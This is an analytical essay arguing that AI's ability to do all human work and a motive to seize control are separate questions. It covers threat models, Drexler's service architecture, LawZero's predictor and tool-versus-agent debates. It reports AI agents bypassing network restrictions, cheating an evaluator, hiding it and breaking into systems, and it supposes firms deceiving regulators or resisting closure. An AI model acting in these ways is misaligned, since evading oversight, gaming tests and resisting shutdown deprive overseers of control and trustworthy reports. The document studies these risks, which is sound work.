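# Why the capacity to automate labor and the motivation to seize control are separate questions

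## What are the two questions, and why are they run together?

People commonly forecast two outcomes for artificial intelligence, labor automation and AI takeover. Labor automation means machines doing work that people were paid to do, and it is full when no task in production needs a person. A takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over human affairs against the will of the people who held it. Evidence about one outcome often doesn't bear on the other, but public discussion often treats them as a single prediction, as though a machine able to do everyone's job would therefore end up in charge.

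In a hypothetical country, machines do all the work, including growing food, drafting contracts, driving trucks, setting broken bones and building the next generation of machines. Nobody has a paid job because human labor is no longer worth paying for. Each system does its task and has no goals beyond it. Parliament still sits, and its decisions still take effect, even when it votes to close a steelworks.

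Suppose robots in some country are clumsy and expensive, so most people still go to work roofing houses, cooking, nursing and repairing power lines. But a group of AI systems controls the payment network, the telephone exchanges and much of the military's command system. The group decides what the government may do and empties the accounts of officials who defy it. It leaves people in their jobs because it needs the power lines repaired. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who studies whether AI could take over the world, wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI systems might take control and keep it while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

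### Automation: able to, or actually doing it

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse, for example, draws blood, lifts patients, keeps records and calms relatives, so a machine that keeps perfect records does part of the nurse's work but doesn't replace the nurse. An economy is in turn a bundle of jobs, including new ones that appear only after machines have taken over older ones. So "AI can do human work" might mean that AI can do some tasks in most jobs, every task in some jobs, or every task in production, and only the last is full automation.

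Machines also aren't used for everything they could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones contain tasks that general-purpose AI could perform or assist with. Actual use is much more uneven. The report gives adoption rates from over half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore to under 10% in many poorer economies, and, within the United States, from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. These figures predate 2026 and have surely risen, but the gap between potential and actual use has ordinary causes that progress in AI does not remove by itself. For example, a robot that folds shirts better than a person may still cost more than employing the person.

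A forecast of automation therefore has to specify whether it means ability or deployment, and many do not. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which describes ability. The dates experts give for full automation in surveys usually concern ability too. Cotra finds the term AGI too vague and instead proposes the milestone of "self-sufficient" AI, meaning AI systems that, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, could keep copying themselves if every human died tomorrow. That milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If people were still building and maintaining the power plants by hand when they died, AI systems capable of that work might still fail to keep the power on.

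### Takeover: the ability and the motive

The definition above doesn't specify what happens to the people, so a takeover need not kill anyone. But the control must last and extend to the things that matter most. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control both to setting goals and to achieving them. It also distinguishes levels of control, so people can lose it at a minor level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a bank that cannot stop its trading software for an afternoon has lost some control, but nobody has taken over the country.

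Takeover capability is the ability to succeed at a takeover if one were attempted, given the defenses in place. The last clause makes it a relative quantity, like the ability to win a war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a schematic way to write this down:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

$C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time $t$, and $C_{\text{control}}$ for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. Nobody has units for either term, so the formula is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, it does not include the number of jobs that AI can do. Learning a job such as cooking is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to gain on its overseers.

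A motive to seize control is a disposition to choose actions *because* they gain or keep control over people. A program that locks its managers out through a bug has no such motive. People who test AI models call such dispositions propensities. The term doesn't imply feelings or consciousness; a disposition is evident from what a system does across many different circumstances.

Control can be a final goal, pursued for its own sake, or an instrumental goal, pursued because it helps to get something else. A tyrant who enjoys ruling has control as a final goal. A system whose only final goal is to keep a factory's output high might block the managers from switching it off, because it can't produce anything while it is off. It would then be seeking control over people as an instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very many final goals make the same means useful, including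 power. It is the main reason anyone expects machines without human passions to want power.

### The inference, step by step

Laid out in full, the reasoning that joins the two predictions runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems will be able to do every job that people do.
2. Soldiering, governing, policing and running power grids are jobs, so AI systems will be able to do those too.
3. Whoever does those jobs holds the means of controlling a society, so AI systems could take control of it.
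4. Therefore they would.

Steps 1 to 3 concern ability. Motive comes in at step 4, and nothing before it has prepared the way.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks, even as a claim about ability. A machine that can do a general's job must still be appointed to it. A coup also requires coordination, and thousands of separate systems, each competent at its own job, might be unable or unwilling to coordinate. They would also have to overcome society's defenses. Still, a society that had handed its army, ministries and power grid to machines would have few defenses that didn't depend on those machines, so step 3 deserves to be taken seriously.

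Step 4 needs much more support. Most armies could storm their own capital, but in most years most of them do not. Governments are still right to think about coups, but they focus on officers' loyalties because the army's ability to carry one out is already known.

Few careful writers would make the four-line argument above as it stands. A better version adds two premises, that a system able to carry out long and difficult work will have goals of its own, and instrumental convergence. With both, step 4 follows with at least some probability, and the argument is respectable. But these premises are about how training shapes a system and what goals lead to, so a person could accept full automation and reject either premise without contradiction.

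People also make the same mistake in the opposite direction, to reassure themselves or others. No robot can yet fix a boiler in an old house, which is a good reason to doubt step 1. But it is little reason to feel safe, since people still fix boilers in the second imagined country.

### Why capability alone is not enough

Bengio and colleagues make the distinction in the *International AI Safety Report* when they discuss loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. (This is a little broader than takeover, because a system could escape everyone's control and then ignore people.) They say loss of control requires three factors: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. They write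 that capability without the propensity is "not sufficient".

Their list of relevant capabilities includes acting autonomously on plans, persuading people, inferring what people believe and want, deceiving them, recognizing when one is being tested, evading oversight, and making and maintaining copies of oneself. Employers pay well for the first few, but hardly any pay for evading oversight, outside of security testing. So the abilities needed for work and for takeover only partly overlap, and a system could improve a lot at one set without improving at the other.

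Bengio and colleagues identify two ways a system could come to have the propensity to undermine control. A person might direct it to do so, out of malice or from a belief that AI deserves more freedom. Or the system might be misaligned, meaning that its behavior or goals depart from what its developers or users intend. One experiment they describe shows how misalignment can arise without malice. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the old spot. It was still just as skilled at getting through the level, but it had learned the wrong goal. The experiment is tiny and has nothing to do with power, but it is a very clear example of a system learning a skill without learning the intended goal.

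The environment depends on people's choices about how critical the systems are that the AI can affect, what access it has to the internet and computing resources, and what it has permission to do. A model with free access to a cloud provider's servers has opportunities that the same model would lack if it only answered customer complaints.

This framework applied to a real case later in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, examined the episode in its September 2026 brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing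 Human Control*. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chairs the safety report, named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: its goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He judged that all three had now occurred together outside the laboratory.

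In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models. They may well be right about where the blame lies, but their claim is about which of the conditions above mattered most, so it only makes sense if those conditions are distinct. It is harder to tell what the agents' behavior reveals about motives, and cheating on a test is very different from wanting to govern. The agents also got in even though they could not do every job in the economy.

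### Where the confusion comes from

The two questions are run together partly because AI would have to be very capable either to automate labor or to seize control, so how seriously people take both predictions depends on how capable they expect AI to become. Capability is also the easiest part to measure, and AI companies rely on it in their safety rules. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a danger threshold from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models: the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. The reasoning is sensible, since AI that can do AI research may speed up the development of other abilities, including dangerous ones. But a reader who sees danger defined by a job description could understandably think that doing the job is itself the danger.

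Legislators do something similar. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligent AI in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines "artificial superintelligence" as either systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or systems with the capabilities to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Neither definition mentions what a system is disposed to do. This is defensible as drafting, since a regulator can test for ability far more easily than for motive and may prefer not to wait, but as a description of the risk it fails to separate ability from motive.

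Campaigners also have practical reasons to present the worries together. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models included successive questions about automating even fulfilling jobs, developing minds that might replace people, and losing control of civilization. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the letter in support of another US bill. Sanders told the Senate in December 2026 that AI threatened job security, privacy and democracy, and ultimately perhaps the future of humanity (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). A pause would address all these worries, so its supporters have little need to separate them.

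When people argue at length, their disagreements about jobs differ from their disagreements about existential risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair. On employment, nearly half of the root disagreements (those that would remain if the others were settled) were about forecasts, chiefly whether new jobs will replace old ones as they have in the past. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about whether the gains would spread and whether governments needed to act. On existential risk, the largest share, 40%, concerned cause and effect. Optimists repeatedly argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm because it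 is designed and not evolved, a premise that the debate about jobs doesn't require. Podcast guests are an odd sample, and their stated arguments may differ from their private reasons, but the pattern fits the reconstruction above.

### What "separable" does and does not mean

Crossing the two questions gives four combinations. Each has at least an imaginable member:

| | Has no motive to seize control | Has the motive |
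|---|---|---|
| **Cannot do all work** | A translation program | An expert hacking system, useless at nursing or plumbing, that breaks into networks so that nobody can stop it |
| **Can do all work** | The machines of the first imagined country | A self-sufficient population of AI systems that removes people from power because they might interfere with its goals |

The right-hand column includes any system motivated to seize control, whether or not it could succeed. A weak chatbot that schemed for power would belong in the top right box, but it would threaten no one because it would lack takeover capability.

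If all four boxes in the table describe something coherent, then the two questions are *logically independent*, meaning that no answer to one entails an answer to the other. The table more or less shows this. But it is a weak result, because logically independent things can still be strongly correlated, as height and a career in professional basketball are.

A much stronger claim would be that the two are statistically uncorrelated. This would mean that, among the systems developers are likely to build, those able to do all work are no more or less likely than the others to have the motive to seize control. This claim is disputed. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behavior that their training rewards by mistake. That points toward some correlation between capability and misalignment, though exploiting a scoring rule is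 not the same as seeking control over people. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the wider evidence on capabilities and propensities is scattered and unevenly evaluated, and many tests measure performance without linking it to loss of control.

The remaining possibility is that the capacity and the motivation are *causally unconnected*, so that changing one would not change the other. This can be false even when no correlation is visible. Suppose that training systems for long projects tended to give them goals, and that developers suppressed the effect with extra safety training. The data would show no correlation, even though the causal link still existed. The two could also be correlated without either causing the other, if a third factor, such as the scale of training, produced both. The central causal question is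 whether skill at long and difficult work brings goals with it, and that question is wide open.

### Three things people mean by "tool"

Much of the argument about whether AI could do all work without wanting anything depends on what people mean by "tool", which has at least three meanings. It can mean something that needs a human operator, like a hammer; something narrow, like a chess program; or something with no goals of its own beyond the task someone has given it.

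Familiar objects can have some of these properties without the others. A dishwasher is narrow but runs without an operator, while a spreadsheet needs an operator but can be used for payrolls, epidemics and wedding plans. The argument that AI is harmless because it is "just a tool" therefore depends on which property is meant. If "tool" means something that needs an operator, the premise is already false of agents, which are systems that choose and carry out a series of actions toward an outcome and adjust as circumstances change. The agents in the OpenAI tests had no one directing their individual steps. The opposite argument has the same weakness. A system that does every job unsupervised is not narrow and needs no operator, but neither fact settles whether it has goals of its own.

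For questions about takeover, a system is *tool-like* if it has no goals beyond its task, however broad its abilities and however long it works alone. Whether such a system could do all human work is a question of engineering as much as of definition. Bengio and colleagues describe work toward tool-like systems that aims to separate predictive ability from agency. The resulting non-agentic systems could help oversee less trustworthy agents. Others have proposed dividing the world's work among many bounded AI services.

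## Could systems with no goals of their own do every job?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest case that systems with no goals of their own could do every job. Drexler pictured a growing collection of systems, which he called comprehensive AI services, that each do some task for a client and together cover everything people want done. When somebody wants a job done that no existing system can do, other systems in the collection build one that can. People who worried about advanced AI had mostly pictured a single machine with its own goals that would improve itself until nobody could match it.

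Such services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of chemistry, history, sport and human motives, but it uses that knowledge only to translate the text it is given, and the task ends when the translation is finished. More knowledge improves the translation without expanding the task.

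The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. People usually cite it as a warning that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal. Drexler pointed out that such a machine might equally well have the goal of translating one paragraph by noon. Instrumental convergence applies to goals that concern the future and have no natural end. A translation system with five seconds and a fixed amount of computing would waste its time trying to acquire more computers, and developers who train for speed and efficiency will tend to train out such behavior.

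A system can act as if it were maximizing a utility function, a score for how good each outcome is, without having any interest in the wider world. Some theorists had argued that any sufficiently rational system must act this way, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem to this effect. But Drexler noted that the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. A system that acts only once meets them trivially, because it cannot have inconsistent preferences.

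AI research is a harder test, because an AI that can improve AI sounds like the self-improving machine that people feared. But AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training methods, building benchmarks, searching for better network structures and laying out chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. If AI can automate human tasks in general, it can automate these. Progress can then speed up further progress without any system rewriting itself, because one set of tools builds the next and each release is a fixed piece of software. In this picture, the research system can produce agents for customers, such as one that books a trip across several websites, but the research doesn't depend on them.

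After large language models such as GPT-4 appeared, Drexler reviewed the report section by section, and his revision partly supports and partly weakens its argument. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but one general model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this fitted the framework well enough, since developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role with further training and prompts. He also found it somewhat reassuring that the models had learned so much about the world from text, without having to act in it.

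In 2019 Drexler argued that a general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services and would offer nothing extra. Language models considerably weakened the first claim because they combined broad abilities in one system. He still saw no good reason to build powerful unitary agents, but he now thought they would be easier to build than he had supposed and would probably arrive anyway. A model without goals can also play a character who has them. Depending on the prompt, it might pursue a modest task or propose a plan for world conquest, and Drexler accepted that a system playing an agent with goals has in effect become one. So a model sold as a service will not necessarily behave like one.

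### A firm made of services

Suppose that a company making electric kettles has owners but no employees. Five AI services do the work:

| Service | Input | Output | What training rewarded | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A brief giving capacity, cost and safety standards | Drawings and a parts list | Designs that pass tests and meet the brief | When a design passes or the computing budget runs out |
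| Purchasing | A parts list, a delivery date and a spending limit | Orders with suppliers | Low cost for parts that arrive on time and to specification | When every part is on order or the money runs out |
| Production | Drawings, parts and a quantity | Packed kettles and a fault log | Few defects and little waste | At the end of the batch |
| Sales | A stock list, a price range and a customer's inquiry | An answer, a quote or a completed order | Accurate answers and orders that customers don't return | When the conversation ends |
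| Planning | The owners' written objective, the latest accounts and market data | A quarterly plan with a budget for each service | Accurate forecasts of what each option would earn if the owners adopted it | When it delivers the plan |

None of these tasks includes surviving or growing. The purchasing service may haggle hard over steel, but it has no use for leftover money once the parts are on order. The production service may have learned to fit lids by reinforcement learning, in which a training program strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. It doesn't follow that the service seeks rewards. As Drexler pointed out, the reward is a signal that shapes the system during training, and the finished system works without receiving any. (It might still have picked up goals along the way, which is a separate dispute about what long and difficult work requires.)

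The column on training matters because a service's inputs and outputs would look the same under a different training objective. If training had rewarded the planning service whenever the owners accepted its plans, the service would have learned to write plans that owners like, including flattering and misleading ones. A sales service trained on revenue alone has the same problem, and might get very good at selling people kettles they don't need. Drexler recommended optimizing advice for the results it would have if the client took it, which gives the adviser no reason to manipulate the client.

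In an ordinary year, the planning service schedules production of 40,000 kettles. A steel supplier goes bankrupt, and purchasing finds another. Customers return kettles with loose handles, the returns show up in the accounts, and the next plan includes money for a redesign. The design service changes the handle, and returns fall.

### Where is the firm's goal?

Even if each part of a kettle firm is tool-like, the firm as a whole is an agent because it pursues profit and adjusts when suppliers fail or handles come loose.

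One way to find the firm's goal is to change one part of the firm at a time and see how its behavior changes. If the owners replace "profit" with "market share" in their written objective, the firm will cut its prices within a quarter or two, although nobody has retrained anything. If they keep the objective but delete the small program that runs the planning service every quarter, the firm will finish its last plan and stop. So the goal is held in the written objective, a loop that keeps comparing results with it, and the accounts that serve as memory, none of which is intelligent.

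At first, the goal belongs to the owners and not to the firm. That is an advantage over an agent whose goals lie somewhere in its trained network, where nobody knows how to find or edit them. But the loop would run the same way no matter who wrote the sentence stating the goal. If the owners died and a trust kept paying the electricity bill, the firm would keep pursuing profit for nobody in particular.

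The firm could seek control over people even if none of its services has that goal. Suppose a regulator is considering a ban on the firm's cheapest heating element. The planning service lists the options with honest forecasts and no preference among them, and the most profitable option is to hide some test results from the regulator. If a program automatically adopts the plan with the highest forecast, the other services will carry out their parts of it, and the firm will have deceived the regulator even though no part of it set out to. If an owner has to approve the plan, the deception will go ahead only if a person approves it.

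Whether the firm would resist being closed also depends on its objective. If the objective covers one quarter and the owners can replace it, an order to close becomes the next objective, and the planning service works out how to sell the machinery. If the objective is to maximize profit over thirty years, and the options include changing who may amend the objective, a plan that prevents closure will score well. Instrumental convergence could therefore apply to the firm as a whole even if it applies to none of its individual services.

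Drexler argued against the assumption that a system made of agents must itself be an agent. There is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences into one, and rational agents who interact often reach an outcome that they all like less than some alternative. Services can also have opposing roles. One can propose designs while another looks for faults in them, and a client can consult either one alone, which would be impossible if they were a single entity. Collusion gets harder when there are more systems, when they differ more from each other, and when they keep no memory of earlier rounds.

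These arguments show that a system made of services need not be an agent, but they don't rule it out, and Drexler didn't claim they did. He accepted that people could combine services into agents of any complexity, that agent-like behavior might emerge without anyone intending it, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. The kettle firm would count as an unsafe agent wherever the line was drawn, because one objective governs it and its services don't check each other.

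Drexler also described systems that fall between a mere collection and an agent. A market economy accumulates capital and improves its technology without anyone planning it. He called such tendencies *tropisms*, after the way plants grow toward light, and expected AI services to show them too. For example, software that provides value and doesn't disrupt its own operation tends to stay in use. He thought it would be circular to argue that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to gain power, since it would already have to be an agent to act for that reason. This seems right, but selection can change a system without anything in it acting for a reason. If many automated firms compete and only those that resist closure last, most firms will eventually resist closure. Drexler conceded the general point when he noted that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors.

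### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Drexler proposed limiting the task. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, focuses on what training teaches a system to prefer. It is developing Scientist AI, which would understand the world as deeply as possible and have no preference about how the world turns out.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* means preferring some outcomes to others, all else being equal, and favoring behavior that leads to the preferred ones. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning. The system the paper proposes, Scientist AI, is meant to have high intelligence,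 few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

Under this definition of a preference, a program that sorts images and is trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but it acquires a preference if its developers artificially double the weight on one category. A language model that only models its training text has no goal relative to that text, though instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software around the model can easily give it one.

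The design combines a generator, which proposes hypotheses and explanations, with an estimator, which assigns probabilities to statements. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the estimator evaluates them impartially, much as a judge can make good use of partisan lawyers.

Training the estimator on ordinary text would be risky because people write to persuade, sell and get their way, and a system that imitates them may pick up their goals. LawZero therefore plans to *contextualize* the data, so that each record states who claimed what and where. A record stating that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth is true, even though his claim is false. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a conventional model would tend to repeat them. A model trained on contextualized data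 would learn more about the people who make such claims, and would have to infer the shape of the Earth from all the evidence.

The other main ingredient is *consequence invariance*, which means that the training process gets no feedback about a prediction's effects on the world. Training therefore cannot favor predictions for bringing about one outcome rather than another. This condition excludes ordinary reinforcement learning.

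Unfortunately, some predictions affect what they predict. Suppose that depositors read a forecast of whether there will be a run on their bank. If the forecast is below 50%, the chance of a run is 10%, and if it is 50% or higher, the chance is 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both accurate, and a system that picks 90% has more or less caused a run on the bank. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the condition for a self-consistent forecast $q$ as

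$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \operatorname{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the system's probability for the event $y$ in circumstances $x$, and $\widetilde{Q}$ is the forecast it releases. The "do" term means we suppose that the system releases $q$. The bank example has two solutions, and other cases may have none.

LawZero proposes asking the estimator only hypothetical questions during training, of the form "if you were to answer $q$, how likely would the event be?" Separate software then chooses among the consistent answers by explicit rules. Somebody still has to write a rule that chooses between a calm bank and a bank run, but people can audit that rule. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these questions remains an open problem.

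### What the safety result proves

Bengio and colleagues call a somewhat developed version of the estimator a "predictor", and they proved a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Their ideal target is the set of probabilities that perfect Bayesian reasoning would give from fixed initial assumptions and fixed data. A predictor's *loss* measures how far its probabilities are from this target.

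They then pick a harmful event, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down, and add a guardrail. The guardrail withholds any answer whose release would, by the predictor's own estimate, raise the odds of the event too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. The ideal target supplies the probabilities for this comparison. Finally, they sort all possible predictors into bands of roughly equal loss. At every step of training,

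$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network is random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous at the start, and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be no more than one in a million. The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that the two numbers are small.

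For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where badly harming 100 users might require 100 wrongly approved replies per user. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence, but the number is so small because the example does. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so a single blind spot about slow emotional manipulation could produce thousands of errors at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, and that their argument weakens if the loss barely penalizes the harmful errors.

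The argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$ relies on consequence invariance. Without feedback about consequences, nothing in training favors the rare predictors that would cause the harm, so training could concentrate on them only by accident. The argument is plausible, but nobody can currently calculate $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$. Testers could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not show that it is small.

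The theorem also requires that nobody has rigged the data or the initial assumptions, that the ideal target is itself safe behind the guardrail, and that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which it often isn't in an emergency room. The bound doesn't cover human misuse or honest mistakes from lack of data. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the result, goes further than the theorem by claiming there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The argument for accuracy has its own premises, and a guardrail that withholds answers makes the system somewhat less useful.

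Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that people could build the predictor into an agentic system, and that their guarantee would not cover the result. The kettle firm's owners would only need to ask the predictor how much each of a thousand plans would earn, then add one line of code that adopts the plan with the highest predicted earnings. The predictor would have no stake in the outcome, but the firm would pursue profit just as before. The owners could read the goal in the code, and a guardrail could veto plans, but only those that risked a harm the owners had thought to specify.

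### Which jobs resist this treatment?

Management looks like the hardest job to divide into bounded tasks, because much of it consists of noticing things that nobody has been assigned to notice. Suppose a customer asking about kettle colors mentions that their last one smelled of burning. The sales service answers the question and the conversation ends, whereas a good human manager would have worried about the smell.

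Drexler argued that the work of running services also divides into separate tasks: consulting clients, choosing and configuring systems, monitoring quality, pooling data and making upgrades. The owners could add a service that reads the day's conversations each night, reports any sign of danger and then stops. A planning service can write a thirty-year plan in an afternoon, so a long-term problem doesn't require a long-lived system. Drexler found it difficult to think of bounded human goals that would be easier to serve with something other than these services.

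This is a good answer for gaps that somebody has already thought of. To catch the others, the firm needs a service that looks for missing tasks, and its instructions would have to be something like "look after the firm". The owners could still run it nightly on a fixed budget. But the more freedom they gave it to act on what it found, the more it would resemble the general agent they were trying to do without. Drexler left open how wide a range of tasks could follow the pattern of translation.

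Time limits cause trouble too. If suppliers learn that the purchasing service stops at midnight, they will make their worst offers at 11:55. The owners can hide the deadline, or start a new session with notes from the old one, but notes leave things out. Hospitals lose information in the same way when nurses change shifts. These problems suggest that dividing the work has drawbacks, and firms may prefer an agent that avoids them, but they don't prove that any job requires a system with goals of its own.

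A related objection is that useful AI has to be active, running experiments and asking questions, and that a predictor would lose out to systems that do this. Bengio and colleagues reply that auditable software around the predictor can do the searching and experimenting, while the predictor learns from records of what earlier searches found. They add that their analysis doesn't cover a predictor trained on feedback from its own actions. This is a serious restriction for physical work, because robots commonly learn to grip, weld or lift by practicing with feedback. Their guarantee gives little assurance about a robot that learned to lift patients this way. Drexler's framework allows for such a robot, since he held that humanlike skills don't imply humanlike goals, but it includes no comparable theorem, and he thought that flexible action in the physical world carried special risks.

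Neither proposal has been tested at anything close to the scale of an economy. Drexler's is a conceptual argument with examples from software engineering. LawZero's work is still under way, and its 2026 safety paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished method. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that the approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data, so it could build on much existing technology. The near-term plan is to use the predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems, with agents to come later. According to Wiblin, who conducted the interview, full-scale training from scratch would be expensive, and LawZero has raised about $35 million, a small sum compared with the leading developers' budgets.

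Even if a single predictor works as intended, several predictors could interact in harmful ways. Two kettle firms might each use one to forecast the other's prices, and each forecast would then influence the prices the other predictor was forecasting. The firms could end up overcharging customers without either predictor aiming at it. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single predictor and leave to future work whether it holds when several interact.

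## Would anyone choose such systems when agents earn more?

A company could run on services that stop when they finish their task, but its owners might still prefer agents. If a rival's agents earn more, the owners will have to match the rival or lose customers to it. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known argument that competition will favor agents.

Branwen, an independent researcher, was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a person decides whether to take it. A "tool" in this debate only provides information, and a person approves and carries out every action. The kettle firm's purchasing service would not count as a tool because it places orders itself.

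### A person in the loop

Branwen's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a person takes up a share $h$ of the total time, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. Suppose that software takes 54 minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes six minutes to check it. Software that worked instantly would make the job ten times faster. But once the software is nine times faster than it was, the lawyer accounts for half of the remaining time, and any further improvement can at most double the speed. So the better the software gets, the more the firm gains by removing the lawyer, perhaps even if a few more bad contracts get through.

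People also add their own mistakes. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a computer, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked among moves the computer suggested. By Branwen's account, human errors increasingly decided games from around 2007, including errors as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Branwen accepted that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once might slow or stop the adoption of agents. He expected the pressure to adopt them to remain, because people would rather arrive without having to drive than get good directions. This is a strong argument against having a person approve every step, but hardly one against the kettle firm, which has no employees to slow it down.

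### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose its own data and decide how to spend its computing time. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature at which a plastic lid starts to warp, to within 1% of the possible range. It will need roughly a hundred tests if it picks temperatures at random, but only seven if it always tests the middle of the range still in question. For an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, the number of tests grows like $1/\varepsilon$ with random temperatures and like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with chosen ones.

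For some skills, passive learning barely works. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system could not learn to grip by studying it. But a robot can learn by trying movements, keeping what works and trying again. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned by predicting the moves of human players. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had contained.

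Branwen also offered what he called a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and ignores what the agent costs to train and how far anyone can trust it.

There is good evidence that choice helps learning, but much of it defines "action" very broadly. Branwen counts a network as acting when it concentrates its computation on one part of an image. The lid-testing procedure also acts in this sense, though its only purpose is to find a temperature. Drexler's AI services could choose data and run experiments within a fixed budget. The argument is more of a problem for LawZero's Scientist AI, which would leave the choice of experiments to separate software. Nobody has measured at scale how much this would reduce performance.

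### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong suggested in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might itself propose being turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool, which is clever, fast and perhaps able to improve itself, so for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. The plan might do this less openly, by having somebody copy the software into an agent or by leading the owner to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

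The kettle firm's planning service could easily produce such a plan. It might forecast that profits would rise by 4% if its plans took effect without waiting for the owners' signatures, and the forecast might be correct. But a planning service trained only to forecast accurately has no stake in whether the owners adopt its plans, just as route-planning software that ranks the motorway first has no stake in whether anybody drives on it. Armstrong therefore went too far in writing that a tool would be "motivated" to bring such a change about.

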